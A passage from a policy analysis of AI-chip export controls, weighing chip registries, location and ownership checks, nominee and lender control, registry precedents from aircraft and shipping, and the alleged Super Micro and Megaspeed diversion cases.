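CNAS estimated that a full programme would cost $10.92 million a year for 500 inspections and $11.82 million for 5,000. The extra inspections would add little because nearly all of the money pays for staff and equipment at 30 offices. A pilot using BIS's existing inspectors could cost less than $1 million. These estimates assume under ten minutes of staff time per chip, which may be too optimistic if embassies also need secure storage and training to recognise fakes.

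A programme of this size would probably miss small thefts. If 100 chips out of a million were missing, 229 checks would have about a 2% chance of finding one, and raising that chance to 90% would take about 23,000 checks. Whether missing them matters depends on what 100 chips can do. CNAS's *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024) notes that leading models for narrower tasks, such as predicting protein sequences, needed only tens to hundreds of controlled chips at the time. Shavit's system also has to catch small groups of chips, because a developer can use fewer chips by spreading a forbidden training run over a year. Shavit estimated that detecting a run of 10^25 operations anywhere among 10 million chips would take 232,000 inspections a year and about 232 inspectors. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

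The formula also assumes that every missing chip fails its check. If smugglers could produce a convincing substitute half of the time, 2% missing would look like 1%, and the probability that 150 checks detect the loss would fall from 95% to 78%. If they could retrieve any chip on request, no number of return requests would reveal the loss.

Even perfect checks test only whether the registered chips are where they should be and held by the right company. Suppose BIS asked for 24 chips from Johor and all 24 arrived on time. The result would be the same if a Beijing company had secretly bought the leasing company the week before, because the chips would not have moved and the name in the registry would not have changed.

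### Chips outside the registry

BIS can select only registered serial numbers for random checks, so the checks cannot find chips that nobody registered. Nuclear inspectors have had the same difficulty. Baker found no case in which a state had tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards, but IAEA inspections repeatedly failed to detect facilities that states had never declared. The IAEA investigated secret facilities in four countries, and it learned about the sites in three of them mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. This suggests that BIS would need informants and purchasing records as well as a good registry.

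The largest group of unregistered chips would be those already sold. Shavit warned in 2023 that there were hundreds of thousands and that governments might not be able to find them all. There are now millions. Nvidia and the server builders could supply their sales records, but these show only the first buyers, so the current owners would have to declare chips that have since been resold. Scher and Thiergart suggest combining such declarations with physical inspections, which work on both old and new chips. BIS could encourage late registration by refusing to license the resale of unregistered chips, which would make them harder to sell in countries where a transfer needs a licence. The problem will shrink as old chips become less useful, but too slowly for governments to ignore it.

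*The Closing Window* (2026) adds that chips become much harder to track once they are spread among many small owners. It recommends selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and giving them remote access instead. That would make the ownership registry shorter and more accurate, but the registry would omit the many users who would otherwise have owned chips. CNAS would exempt purchases of eight chips or fewer as long as such purchases remained a small part of the market. This exemption would be risky without a rule against splitting orders, because 128 shell companies could buy eight chips each and together own as many as the Johor data centre.

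US rules may not cover some foreign resales. If the leasing company sold its chips to an ordinary company in Japan, the new rule's list of five countries would not apply, and BIS might never hear of the sale. Convergence Analysis suggested extending the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies US export controls to some goods made abroad with American technology. Foreign companies that failed to report transfers could then lose access to American suppliers and future chips. This would mainly deter companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia and would have little effect on a shell company that plans to disappear after one deal. Avellar and Grunewald accept that a registry may not cover re-exports from every country because it would depend on foreign governments' cooperation.

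### Privacy, trade secrets and sovereignty

Location checks disclose only a rough area, but a registry would show how many chips each company has and where. A competitor could use this to estimate how large a model the company could train, and a hostile state could use it to choose targets. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund answers privacy concerns about location checks by pointing out that companies such as Nvidia already collect much more intrusive data from their customers. That defence is weaker for a registry, because it would put all owners' information in one place and give the government access to it. Export filings are a better precedent, because they already contain commercially sensitive information that the government keeps confidential. Consumers have less to worry about, because Shavit's system excludes personal computers and gaming GPUs.

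Inspections worry owners more than the list does, because a visitor or equipment might expose a model or its training data. Baker replies that states accepted similar risks in nuclear arms control. Nearly all of them agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Governments that accepted this could presumably accept a list of data centres. Baker admits that states will probably tolerate less inconvenience for AI than for nuclear weapons, as long as they consider AI a less urgent danger.

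The most difficult objection to an American registry may be that it infringes other countries' sovereignty. Convergence Analysis expected US allies to protest if Washington made companies worldwide report the sales they make to each other. Treaty members inspect one another, but under an American registry a country such as Malaysia would hand over a list of its chips and get no list of American chips in return. Baker's historical evidence suggests starting small. Nuclear inspectors began with research reactors and later gained access to all of a state's nuclear facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's medium-range missiles before they moved on to long-range ones. A pilot in one or two willing countries, with the host government holding a copy of the data, would fit that pattern.

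*Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published by Tech Policy Press, argues that honest American companies would bear the cost of tracking while smuggling networks kept hiding the real users behind third countries and complicated finance. It favours having Congress monitor who acquires the chips instead. A registry comes closer to that than signal timing does. It would make some evasion harder, because a front company would have to accept responsibility for particular serial numbers, but it would still record whatever name the front company gave.

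## Would a registry name the beneficial controller?

A registry would not name the beneficial controller by itself, because an honest owner can fill in its entry correctly without revealing who decides what the chip computes. A more ambitious registry would require owners to disclose who owns or controls them. Its designers would need a legal test of ownership or control, and existing law on money laundering, sanctions and export licensing offers several. These tests work well in ordinary cases, but a careful lawyer can arrange a company's affairs to avoid any of them.

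The designers would also have to decide which company to test. In the original Johor example, they would have to test the tenant, because the Chinese parent has no stake in the leasing company. From here on, we will suppose instead that the Chinese parent wants to control the leasing company secretly.

### Three legal tests

A beneficial-ownership test is meant to identify the individuals behind a company. Anti-money-laundering laws commonly set the threshold at 25% of the shares, and many also cover people who exercise control in some other way. The US Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, for example, covers anyone who owns or controls at least 25% of a company or has "substantial control" over it. An official can check the percentage against a share register, if there is a reliable one, but has to judge whether someone has substantial control, and most of the evidence for that is in private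 contracts and conversations.

Majority-ownership rules start from a list of restricted names. Until September 2025, the Entity List covered a listed company's legally distinct foreign subsidiary only if BIS listed the subsidiary too. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule, explains that listed companies could get around their listing by setting up new foreign companies, which BIS then had to find and list one at a time. The rule automatically extended the restrictions to any foreign company of which listed entities own at least 50%, directly or indirectly. Exporters became strictly liable for mistakes, so they had to find out who owned their customers.

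The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended it from 10 November 2025, and the suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026. A few days before then, BIS issued *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which extends the suspension until 10 January 2027. Kharon, a company that sells ownership data for compliance checks, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had signalled the extension in September, citing efforts to reach a broader deal with China. The rule was therefore still suspended on 5 December 2026, and listing Megaspeed in November did not automatically cover its subsidiary Speedmatrix, which BIS listed by name.

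The headquarters test depends on whether a company's ultimate parent is in China rather than on a list, so it covers a new subsidiary from its first day. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that exporters had been unsure whether the test lapsed when BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, and that BIS's May 2026 guidance confirmed that the test still applies. The law firm advises exporters to trace their customers' ultimate beneficial owners, wherever those customers operate.

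But the test is for a parent company, and some chains of ownership end with a person. If a businesswoman in Shanghai personally owns a company with a real head office in Singapore, that company may have no parent company in China. A Chinese company could also move its headquarters to Singapore and leave most of its engineers in Shenzhen. The Bureau of Industry and Security seems to have had such cases in mind in its November 2026 rule on remote access, in which it tells data centres and chip exporters to look for direct or indirect ownership "or control" by persons in China. That is broader than the headquarters test, which still determines whether a licence is needed.

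A headquarters test can also encourage companies to restructure. According to Morrison Foerster, the new licence requirement for Malaysia exempts buyers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in the US, so a buyer with something to hide has a reason to put an American holding company at the top of its ownership chain.

### Sixty per cent of sixty per cent

Suppose company A owns 60% of company B, and B owns 60% of company C, the leasing company in Johor. A can outvote B's other shareholders and choose B's directors, who can use B's 60% stake to choose C's directors, so A controls both companies. But A's economic share of C is only 36% (0.6 × 0.6). If C paid out $100 in dividends and B passed on its whole share, A would get $36.

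If A is on the Entity List, the Affiliates Rule also restricts C. Kharon explains that the calculation "resets" at each level, as it does under the Treasury rule that BIS copied, so A's 60% stake makes B restricted, and B's 60% stake then makes C restricted. A 50% rule that multiplied the percentages would not cover C, because A's share would be only 36%. A beneficial-ownership test that multiplied them would still identify A's owner, at 36%, assuming that one person owned all of A. One more 60% link would reduce the share to 21.6%, below the usual 25% threshold, although control would be unbroken.

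Resetting can also restrict companies that the listed owners may not control. In Kharon's example, two listed companies own 35% and 15% of a company that owns half of another. That second company is restricted, though the listed companies' combined economic share of it is only 25%. The rule can also miss companies that a listed owner may control through a stake just below the threshold. If A owned 49% of B and thousands of small investors owned the rest, A would probably win every vote, but the rule would not apply to B or to anything B owned. IFRS 10, the international accounting standard on group accounts, handles this case better. In one of its examples, an investor controls a company with 48% of the votes because no other shareholder has more than 1%.

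Suppose five people each own 20% of the leasing company. None of them reaches 25%, so a test based only on percentages would find no beneficial owner, even if the five have agreed to vote together and so control the company. The Affiliates Rule adds stakes together, but only those of restricted owners. The company would be restricted if three listed shareholders held 20% each, but not if only two did. The rule would not count the stakes of five unlisted shareholders with ties to a Beijing company.

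British company law treats shareholders who have arranged to exercise their rights together as if each held the combined stake, which in this case is 100%. But the arrangement may be no more than a phone call, and the registrar will learn about it only if one of the five admits it.

The table applies the tests to the leasing company. It assumes that A is on the Entity List and is headquartered in China, and that one person owns all of A. It also assumes that the officials know the true shareholdings, except in the case of the nominee, who holds shares for somebody else.

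| Who controls the leasing company | 25% ownership test | Affiliates Rule, if in force | Headquarters test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, through two 60% stakes | Found, at 36% | Restricted | Found |
| A, through three 60% stakes | Missed, at 21.6% | Restricted | Found |
| Five allies with 20% each | Missed | Restricted only if at least three are listed | Probably missed |
| A, as a lender with no shares | Missed | Not restricted | Probably missed |
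| A, through a nominee with all the shares | Finds the nominee | Not restricted on the declared facts | Missed on the declared facts |

### Control without shares

A lender can have more power over a company than its shareholders do. Suppose the leasing company's 128 servers cost $40 million, of which the Malaysian shareholders provide $2 million. A fund in Hong Kong, financed by the Chinese company, lends the other $38 million. Under the loan agreement the fund must approve every tenant, can demand repayment at any time and can take the shares if the leasing company does not pay. The shareholders can refuse the fund's instructions only if they can find $38 million elsewhere. The registry would still be correct to name them as the owners, because the fund would hold no shares.

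The lender's veto over tenants would be suspicious, because an ordinary bank mainly cares whether a tenant can pay. Many honest lenders take chips or shares as security, so a large loan would not be suspicious in itself.

A long lease can separate title from control even more thoroughly. If the leasing company leased the chips to one customer for six years, with an option to buy them for a dollar at the end, the customer would have them for most or all of their useful life. US accounting rules would treat such a lease much like a purchase financed with a loan. But an ownership registry would name the leasing company throughout the lease.

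The simplest way to hide the controller is to use a nominee, who appears as the shareholder but has privately agreed to act for someone else. A Malaysian director could hold all the shares, sign a declaration that they belong to the Chinese company, and give that company a signed, undated transfer form. Any official who asked for the share register would get a genuine document that named only the director.

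US rules deliberately leave most control without ownership outside the percentage tests. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*, BIS has confirmed that the rule does not cover a company that listed entities control if they own less than 50% of it. A significant minority stake or a shared director is a red flag that obliges the exporter to investigate further. Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule* describes a similar bright-line test at the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs US sanctions and has historically applied the test by nominal ownership, not control.

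A bright-line ownership threshold is easier and fairer to apply. An exporter in California can look up a percentage but cannot easily judge who dominates a company's board in Kuala Lumpur, and it would be harsh to hold the exporter strictly liable for guessing wrong. OFAC softens the rule a little by also considering who takes part in a transaction. Under OFAC's 2014 guidance, an American may not sign a contract with a sanctioned executive acting for a company, even if the company is not under sanctions. The company can still make the deal if a colleague who is not sanctioned signs instead.

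ArentFox Schiff note that exporters may not deal with a company if they know, or have reason to know, that it is acting as a front for a listed entity in a forbidden transaction. This ban applies however small the listed entity's stake and continues while the Affiliates Rule is suspended, so the law already covers the nominee in Johor. But BIS lacks a way to find out about the nominee, and asking for ownership percentages may not provide one. Under the Affiliates Rule, a licence applicant who could not establish a customer's ownership had to describe what checks it had made and why they had failed. ArentFox Schiff ask how BIS would decide such an application if it could not determine the ownership either.

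### How much a passed check proves

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure how far a piece of evidence should change an official's mind. Suppose that 1,000 companies own AI chips and that 100 of them, or 10%, are fronts for someone to whom BIS would refuse a licence. An official picks one company and looks at the result of a check. The probability that it is a front, if it passed, is:

**P(front, given a pass) = P(pass, given a front) × P(front) ÷ P(pass)**

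If the fronts keep their chips where they declared them, they are as likely as honest companies to produce a correct reading in a location check. If 98% of each group do, the official sees correct readings from 98 fronts and 882 honest companies. Fronts make up 10% of those 980 companies, the same share as before the check. A more accurate check would not help, since it would raise the rate of correct readings equally in both groups.

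Now suppose the official checks ownership, and 95% of honest companies and 40% of fronts pass. Some honest companies fail because their paperwork is poor or their investors are hard to trace, and some fronts pass because they have a convincing nominee.

| Result | Honest companies | Fronts | Chance that a company with this result is a front |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check yet | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Correct location reading | 882 | 98 | 10% |
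| Passes the ownership check | 855 | 40 | 4.5% |
| Fails the ownership check | 45 | 60 | 57% |

The ownership check is useful because fronts fail it more often than honest companies do. Still, a company that passes has roughly a 1 in 22 chance of being a front, and 45 of the 105 companies that fail are honest. A failure would justify demanding loan agreements and leases, but it would be a poor basis for a public accusation.

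These figures are invented, and changing them can change the conclusion. If only 1% of the companies were fronts, a company that failed would have about an 11% chance of being one, because most failures would be honest companies with bad paperwork. Fronts would also adapt. If better nominees let 80% of them pass, a pass would lower the chance that a company is a front only from the original 10% to 8.6%, and officials might feel much more reassured than they should.

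A second check helps if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. In the original example, a company that failed two independent checks of the same quality would have a 94% chance of being a front. But two checks that rely on the same share register are not independent, because one convincing nominee would get past both. Avellar and Grunewald warn that automated screening services can miss sophisticated buyers when the services' data are incomplete or out of date. A second service that uses the same data would add little.

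Location checks do provide some information about fronts if fronts are more likely than other companies to move their chips. If 30 of the 100 fronts had smuggled their chips to China and failed the check, and every other company had passed, 70 of the 970 companies that passed would be fronts, or 7.2%. The check would not distinguish those 70 from the other 900.

### Aircraft and ships

The United States has long kept a register of civil aircraft, which, like AI chips, are valuable, mobile and marked with serial numbers. Foreigners generally cannot register an aircraft in their own names, but they can transfer the title to an American trustee, often a bank, which registers the aircraft and lets them keep using it. The arrangement is legal, and the trustee's name in the register is correct. Federal rules limit foreigners to 25% of the combined power to direct or remove the trustee, but the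 trustee normally plays no part in deciding where the aircraft flies.

In 2013 the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the register lacked important information for about 5,600 aircraft, or 54% of those in trusts for non-citizens. The missing information included who the trustees held the aircraft for and who operated them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2020 that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still generally relied on applicants to certify their own eligibility and did not verify key information.

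In April 2014, The New York Times found a business jet at Tehran's Mehrabad airport. Anyone could see where the aircraft was, and its tail number led to the registered owner, the Bank of Utah. But the bank was only a trustee and could not explain what the jet was doing in Iran. It later emerged that a Ghanaian mining company had been using the jet. Accurate information about the site and the registered owner had not been enough to identify the user, and it would not be enough in Johor either.

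The FAA's response suggests a useful rule for chips. Under its 2013 policy, a trustee should be able to tell the agency within two business days who normally operates an aircraft and where the aircraft is based. The register need not name the operator, as long as the registered owner has a duty to know the name and provide it quickly. A similar duty would suit a company that leases chips to a neocloud, when that neocloud changes from time to time. It would work less well for the neocloud's tenants, whom the leasing company may not know.

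Ships are better identified than aircraft but can be registered in more places. Each large merchant ship has an International Maritime Organization (IMO) number that stays the same when its name, flag or owner changes. Since 2004 it has also had to carry a record of its successive flags, registered owners and managers, including anyone who has hired it without a crew. This record covers operators as well as owners, which a minimal chip registry would not. But it need not include the people who control the registered owner, which is often a company whose only asset is the ship.

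Shipowners can also choose which country's register to use. The UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, finds that more than 70% of the world fleet's carrying capacity is registered under a foreign flag, most often that of Liberia, Panama or the Marshall Islands. Critics call some of these registers "flags of convenience" because the owner may have no other connection with the country. In 2003, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) studied how shipowners hide their identities. It found that they mostly used ordinary corporate devices, such as nominee shareholders, nominee directors and bearer shares, which belong to whoever has the certificate. It concluded that the registers were not the main problem, although some advertised anonymity. Chip owners could use the same corporate devices to hide their identities, even if a registry had perfect serial numbers.

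UNCTAD nevertheless publishes figures for the countries from which companies commercially manage their fleets, and it gets much of the data from commercial shipping databases. This is encouraging, because it means the company in charge of a ship is often known to the trade even when the flag register does not name it. But shipping companies use foreign flags mostly to save money and avoid regulation. They have little reason to hide from their customers, whereas a front company for a restricted buyer has reason to hide who controls it.

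### Company registers

Officials could try to fill the gap in a chip registry by looking up each owner in a register of beneficial owners. The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) originally estimated that the Corporate Transparency Act would require about 32.6 million companies to report their beneficial owners. But in March 2025 FinCEN exempted all companies formed in the United States, along with their beneficial owners. Only foreign companies registered to do business in an American state still had to report, and they did not have to name American beneficial owners.

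This matters for chips because a smuggler can set up a Delaware company to buy servers inside the United States before exporting them. Under the original rule, such a company would usually have had to give FinCEN a name, true or false, but after March 2025 it did not. The change did not affect the Malaysian leasing company, which the original rule would have covered only if it had registered to do business in an American state. For most foreign chip owners, BIS would have to collect the information itself or depend on other countries' registers.

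Since 2016, the United Kingdom has required companies to name the people with significant control over them, and the register is public. For most of that time, the registrar, Companies House, accepted this information without verifying who had supplied it. Compulsory identity checks for directors and controllers began in November 2025. The checks make it harder to register a company in the name of someone who doesn't exist or hasn't agreed, but a willing nominee can still pass them with a real passport.

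### The case for making owners sign

The best argument for asking owners who controls them is that an owner hiding its controller would have to make a false written statement. At present, the leasing company in Johor may never have told BIS anything. If it is secretly working for a Beijing company, a prosecutor has to reconstruct the deal and prove that the people involved knew they were breaking export rules. If the director had to sign a statement every year that nobody else could choose the tenants or give orders about the chips, the private declaration for the Chinese company would be strong evidence that the director had knowingly lied. The prosecutor would not have to show what the chips had computed, or even that they had moved.

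A knowingly false statement to the US government can carry five years in prison, and wilful violations of export-control law, which also prohibits false statements to BIS, can carry twenty. These penalties would make nominees harder to find, since a lawyer who is happy to hold shares for an unnamed client might refuse to sign a false declaration about the arrangement. Anyone involved would also find it harder to claim ignorance later. Avellar and Grunewald would also have the seller sign a statement that it had verified the buyer's beneficial ownership, as part of enhanced know-your-customer checks.

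The wording of the question would matter greatly. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a literally true but misleading answer was not perjury. A director asked only for "the owner" of the leasing company could truthfully give the name on the share register, and five allies with 20% each could truthfully declare that nobody owned 25%. BIS would do better to ask who can approve or remove tenants, who has lent more than a certain amount and on what terms, and whether any shareholder acts on someone else's instructions. Those questions would cover the loan, the lease and the nominee without requiring the owner to decide what counts as control.

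Making false filings a crime deters few people if nobody investigates them. In 2018, Companies House announced Britain's first successful prosecution for false company information. The defendant, Kevin Brewer, had registered companies in the names of politicians to show how easy it was, and had told the politicians about it. A court ordered him to pay more than £12,000. Catching someone who was trying to hide would have taken detective work, and a chip registry would need a budget for such work too.

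Many of the people who signed for foreign owners would also be out of reach of American courts unless another country extradited them. BIS could still put the company on the Entity List without a trial. As with unreported resales, that threat would worry a bank or an established neocloud much more than it would a shell company, whose nominee director may not know who the client is.

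## How do resellers and front companies hide the real buyer?

Resellers and front companies can hide the real buyer by giving the seller a plausible customer to put on its paperwork. The seller checks that customer, ships the chips and usually has little legal responsibility for what happens to them next. In the best-documented case, US prosecutors allege that people linked to the server builder Super Micro sold machines to a company in South-East Asia, which sent them on to China. The evidence is less clear for Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company on the Entity List, because prosecutors have charged nobody and BIS listed the company for a risk of diversion rather than proven diversion.

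Chip-smuggling prosecutions are no longer rare. In a joint statement on Megaspeed, the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) counted 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration.

### What a seller has to know

BIS can fine a company that exports a chip without the required licence even if the company made an honest mistake, and the fine can reach twice the value of the sale. But a seller that delivers the chips lawfully is liable for the buyer's later violation only if it had "knowledge" of it, which US export rules define broadly. A seller has knowledge if it is certain of the violation or aware that one is highly probable. Officials can infer that awareness if the seller consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them.

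A seller that sees no warning signs can generally rely on what the customer tells it. If it does see one, it has to get a satisfactory explanation before it ships. The warning signs in BIS's May 2025 guidance on AI chips included customers that had never bought such chips before the October 2022 controls, and data centres that could not show they had enough power, cooling or space.

Suppose the leasing company in Johor bought its 1,024 chips to send them to Shenzhen. It would be liable for the re-export. The Singapore reseller might have noticed that the leasing company had no customers and no data centre, and a prosecutor could argue that this amounted to knowledge. The distributor dealt only with the reseller, perhaps for years, and saw an ordinary order. Nvidia might not have known that the leasing company existed. The further a seller is from the last buyer, the fewer facts a prosecutor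 can accuse it of ignoring. The large companies that BIS could most easily punish are therefore often the ones least likely to have known about the re-export.

A seller usually resolves a warning sign by asking for another document, such as a lease or a signed statement about the end user. A convincing forgery protects an honest seller as well as a genuine document would, but BIS learns nothing about the real buyer from it.

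### The Super Micro servers

On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against three men. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder of Super Micro, a board member and its senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* states that the facts in the indictment are allegations.

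According to prosecutors, Liaw and Chang directed executives of a South-East Asian company, known in the indictment as Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them through its facilities in Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Neither the defendants nor Super Micro had a licence to send them there.

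The department says Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. News reports often give that total as the value of the smuggled goods, but the only amount the department specifically describes as diverted is at least $510 million, about a fifth of the total, between late April and mid-May 2025.

Super Micro's compliance staff noticed that Company-1's orders were growing, put shipments on hold and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which examines the indictment. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang got around the holds, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to make it appear that Company-1 had enough data-centre space. If so, staff saw the warning signs, but senior people at the seller did not want anyone to act on them.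 The knowledge standard does little to prevent this, although it makes those people liable if a prosecutor later finds their messages.

Prosecutors also allege that the group placed thousands of dummy servers (non-working replicas) where Company-1 was supposedly storing its purchases. Super Micro's auditors inspected one warehouse in August 2025. Before a Commerce Department inspection in December, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto dummy servers and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them. The indictment also accuses Sun of making false statements to the Commerce officer during the inspection, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

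A serial number on a sticker was therefore worthless as evidence. CSET's favorable view of physical inspections can be justified only if inspectors test the machines as well as look at them. A replica has no working chip to sign a challenge, so an inspector would have discovered the fraud by opening one box and trying to start the server. Warehouses may not have enough power to run an AI server, so inspectors might have to take one somewhere else to test it.

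Reviewing a sample of sales had not exposed the alleged scheme either, although by the prosecutors' timeline it was already under way. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) reports that a 2024 internal inquiry examined 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone at Super Micro had tried to evade export controls.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that the court will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and faces trial in March 2027. Chang has not appeared in court. Sun admitted his own part in the scheme by pleading guilty, but no court has yet made a finding about Liaw or Chang.

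Super Micro is not a defendant. In *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang*, Liang (2026) called the company a victim and said the scheme had deceived its compliance team. In August, an investigation led by Super Micro's independent directors reported no evidence that current senior managers had known about the scheme. Gerut notes that a federal grand jury and the Securities and Exchange Commission had also subpoenaed the company, and that authorities in Taiwan had detained four of its employees for questioning.

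The table shows what each check could have done if it had existed at the time and the allegations are true.

| Check | Would it have raised an alarm? | When? |
|---|---|---|
| Timing check | Yes, if new chips had a deadline to report; no, if Company-1 could declare them in storage indefinitely | At the first missed deadline, possibly in 2024 |
| Registry entry | Not from the owner's name, because Company-1 really was the buyer; yes, if inspectors had matched entries to working chips | At the August 2025 audit at the latest |
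| Ownership check | Doubtful, because the alleged scheme did not depend on who owned Company-1 | Perhaps never |

The timing check is the most promising of the three, but it depends on a limit on how long chips can stay in storage. Company-1 allegedly pretended that its servers were in warehouses. An honest owner's stored servers would not respond to a landmark either. A regulator could allow storage for a limited time, such as 90 days, and then require the owner to connect the chips or present them for testing. Few honest buyers would mind, since AI chips lose value quickly and earn nothing in storage.

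The ownership check does worst because Company-1 could act for a hidden buyer without being owned by it. Company-1's important relationship was with brokers who had customers in China, and a share register would not have listed those brokers.

### Megaspeed's owners

Megaspeed was spun off in 2023 from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state-backed investors, according to World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, which summarises a New York Times investigation. BIS introduced its licence requirement for companies with Chinese parents the same year. The timing doesn't show why the companies separated, but it makes Megaspeed's ownership after the split important.

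Even specialists have not settled who owns Megaspeed. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, describes a "web" of ultimate beneficial owners who may have ties to China. BIS gives "7Road International" as another name for both the Singapore and Thai companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). This shared alias gives investigators a lead, but it does not establish who held Megaspeed's shares when the company bought its chips.

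Sources also differ on who its chief executive is. Commerce and Justice say that BIS agents interviewed Alice Huang as chief executive in June 2025. A letter from Senator Cotton's office (2025) four months later, based on press reports, names James Tan, a Singaporean living in Shanghai, as chief executive. Both could be right if the company had changed chief executives. A registry would have to record the date of such a change, or investigators might question the wrong person about a sale.

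### Megaspeed's purchases

Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary quickly bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia's most advanced products, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. Most of them came from the American branch of Inspur, a Chinese server maker under US restrictions. C4ADS estimates that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware in total from 2022 to 2025.

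The much larger figure of $13.3 billion comes from internal records that Reuters reviewed. The Straits Times published the agency's breakdown in *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). The records contain 110 entries from 2024 and 2025, including purchases, rentals, leases, deposits and loans. Some entries amend or overlap with others, so the total is neither Megaspeed's revenue nor the value of its chips. Reuters could not establish which deals went ahead, who used all the equipment or whether anyone obtained the necessary licences.

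| Recorded deal | Other party | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Refundable deposit for 615 computing modules | Apex, Alibaba's Singapore unit | $2.12 billion |
| Refundable deposit for 440 Blackwell systems | Apex | $1.52 billion |
| Additional computing capacity, due by February 2026 | Apex | $1.1 billion |
| 96 megawatts of data-centre capacity for seven years | YTL DC South, Malaysia | $897 million |
| 249 GB300 Blackwell modules | Aivres, a US supplier linked to Inspur | $804 million |
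| 2,362 servers with H100 chips | Aivres | $578 million |
| 2,248 servers with H200 chips | Aivres | $547 million |

Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary, placed the orders with Aivres. A registry would presumably have listed it as the owner of those machines, but the records suggest that Apex paid for much of the hardware. Apex's two large deposits both came to about $3.45 million per system. Speedmatrix's order for GB300 modules came to $3.2 million each, or $3.8 million with additional components. If the systems were similar, Apex's deposits would have covered most or all of the purchase price. A customer that finances the machines it uses may have as much influence over them as the lender in the Johor example, although a deposit alone does not entitle it to give orders.

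Speedmatrix ordered 2,248 H200 servers, and Apex had a separate $445 million agreement involving the same number of computing modules. Speedmatrix may therefore have bought the servers specifically for Apex. The matching quantities are circumstantial evidence, but an investigator who saw only the registry would not have that evidence.

InternetUA's *Чипи Nvidia на $13,3 млрд для клієнтів із Китаю* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Reuters's reporting, adds that Apex prepaid about $4.2 billion to Megaspeed and other contractors for computing in the region. It also says the records do not prove that any hardware physically reached China. Alibaba denies that Apex broke US export rules.

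### Where were Megaspeed's chips?

BIS agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed in June 2025, but the joint statement does not give the results. Senator Cotton's office cites a press report that US officials had found controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre, and that Megaspeed's offices in Malaysia and Singapore were nearly empty.

After its own visits, Nvidia said in November 2025 that the chips its partners had shipped to Megaspeed were "where they are supposed to be", according to the news aggregator Crypto News Navigator. But its staff had seen only a few thousand Blackwell chips in the data centres. An Nvidia official said inspections of separate warehouses had confirmed that the rest had not gone to China, but did not say whether the number of chips in the warehouses matched the number missing from the data centres. In December, Nvidia said it had identified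 "substantially" all the products and would visit again.

Counting boxes was probably a reasonable first step, but it would not have detected replicas like those in the Super Micro case unless someone tested them. Nvidia's statement also covered only the chips' location, so even if it was accurate, it did not address whether Speedmatrix was running some of them for Alibaba.

It is hard for Nvidia to control sales that go through other companies. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after BIS asked it for sales records. Yet the Reuters records include Speedmatrix's $804 million order for Blackwell modules from Aivres in July, and Crypto News Navigator's account implies that another batch of Blackwell chips arrived around November. The July order may never have gone ahead, and the later batch may already have been on order when Nvidia listed Megaspeed. Nvidia could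 refuse to deal with Megaspeed, but stopping the deliveries also depended on Aivres and any other reseller in between.

Nvidia may also have had an earlier warning. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, told lawmakers that US authorities had sought records related to Megaspeed in late 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026). Such a request would give a seller good reason to ask questions, though it does not prove that the customer has done anything wrong.

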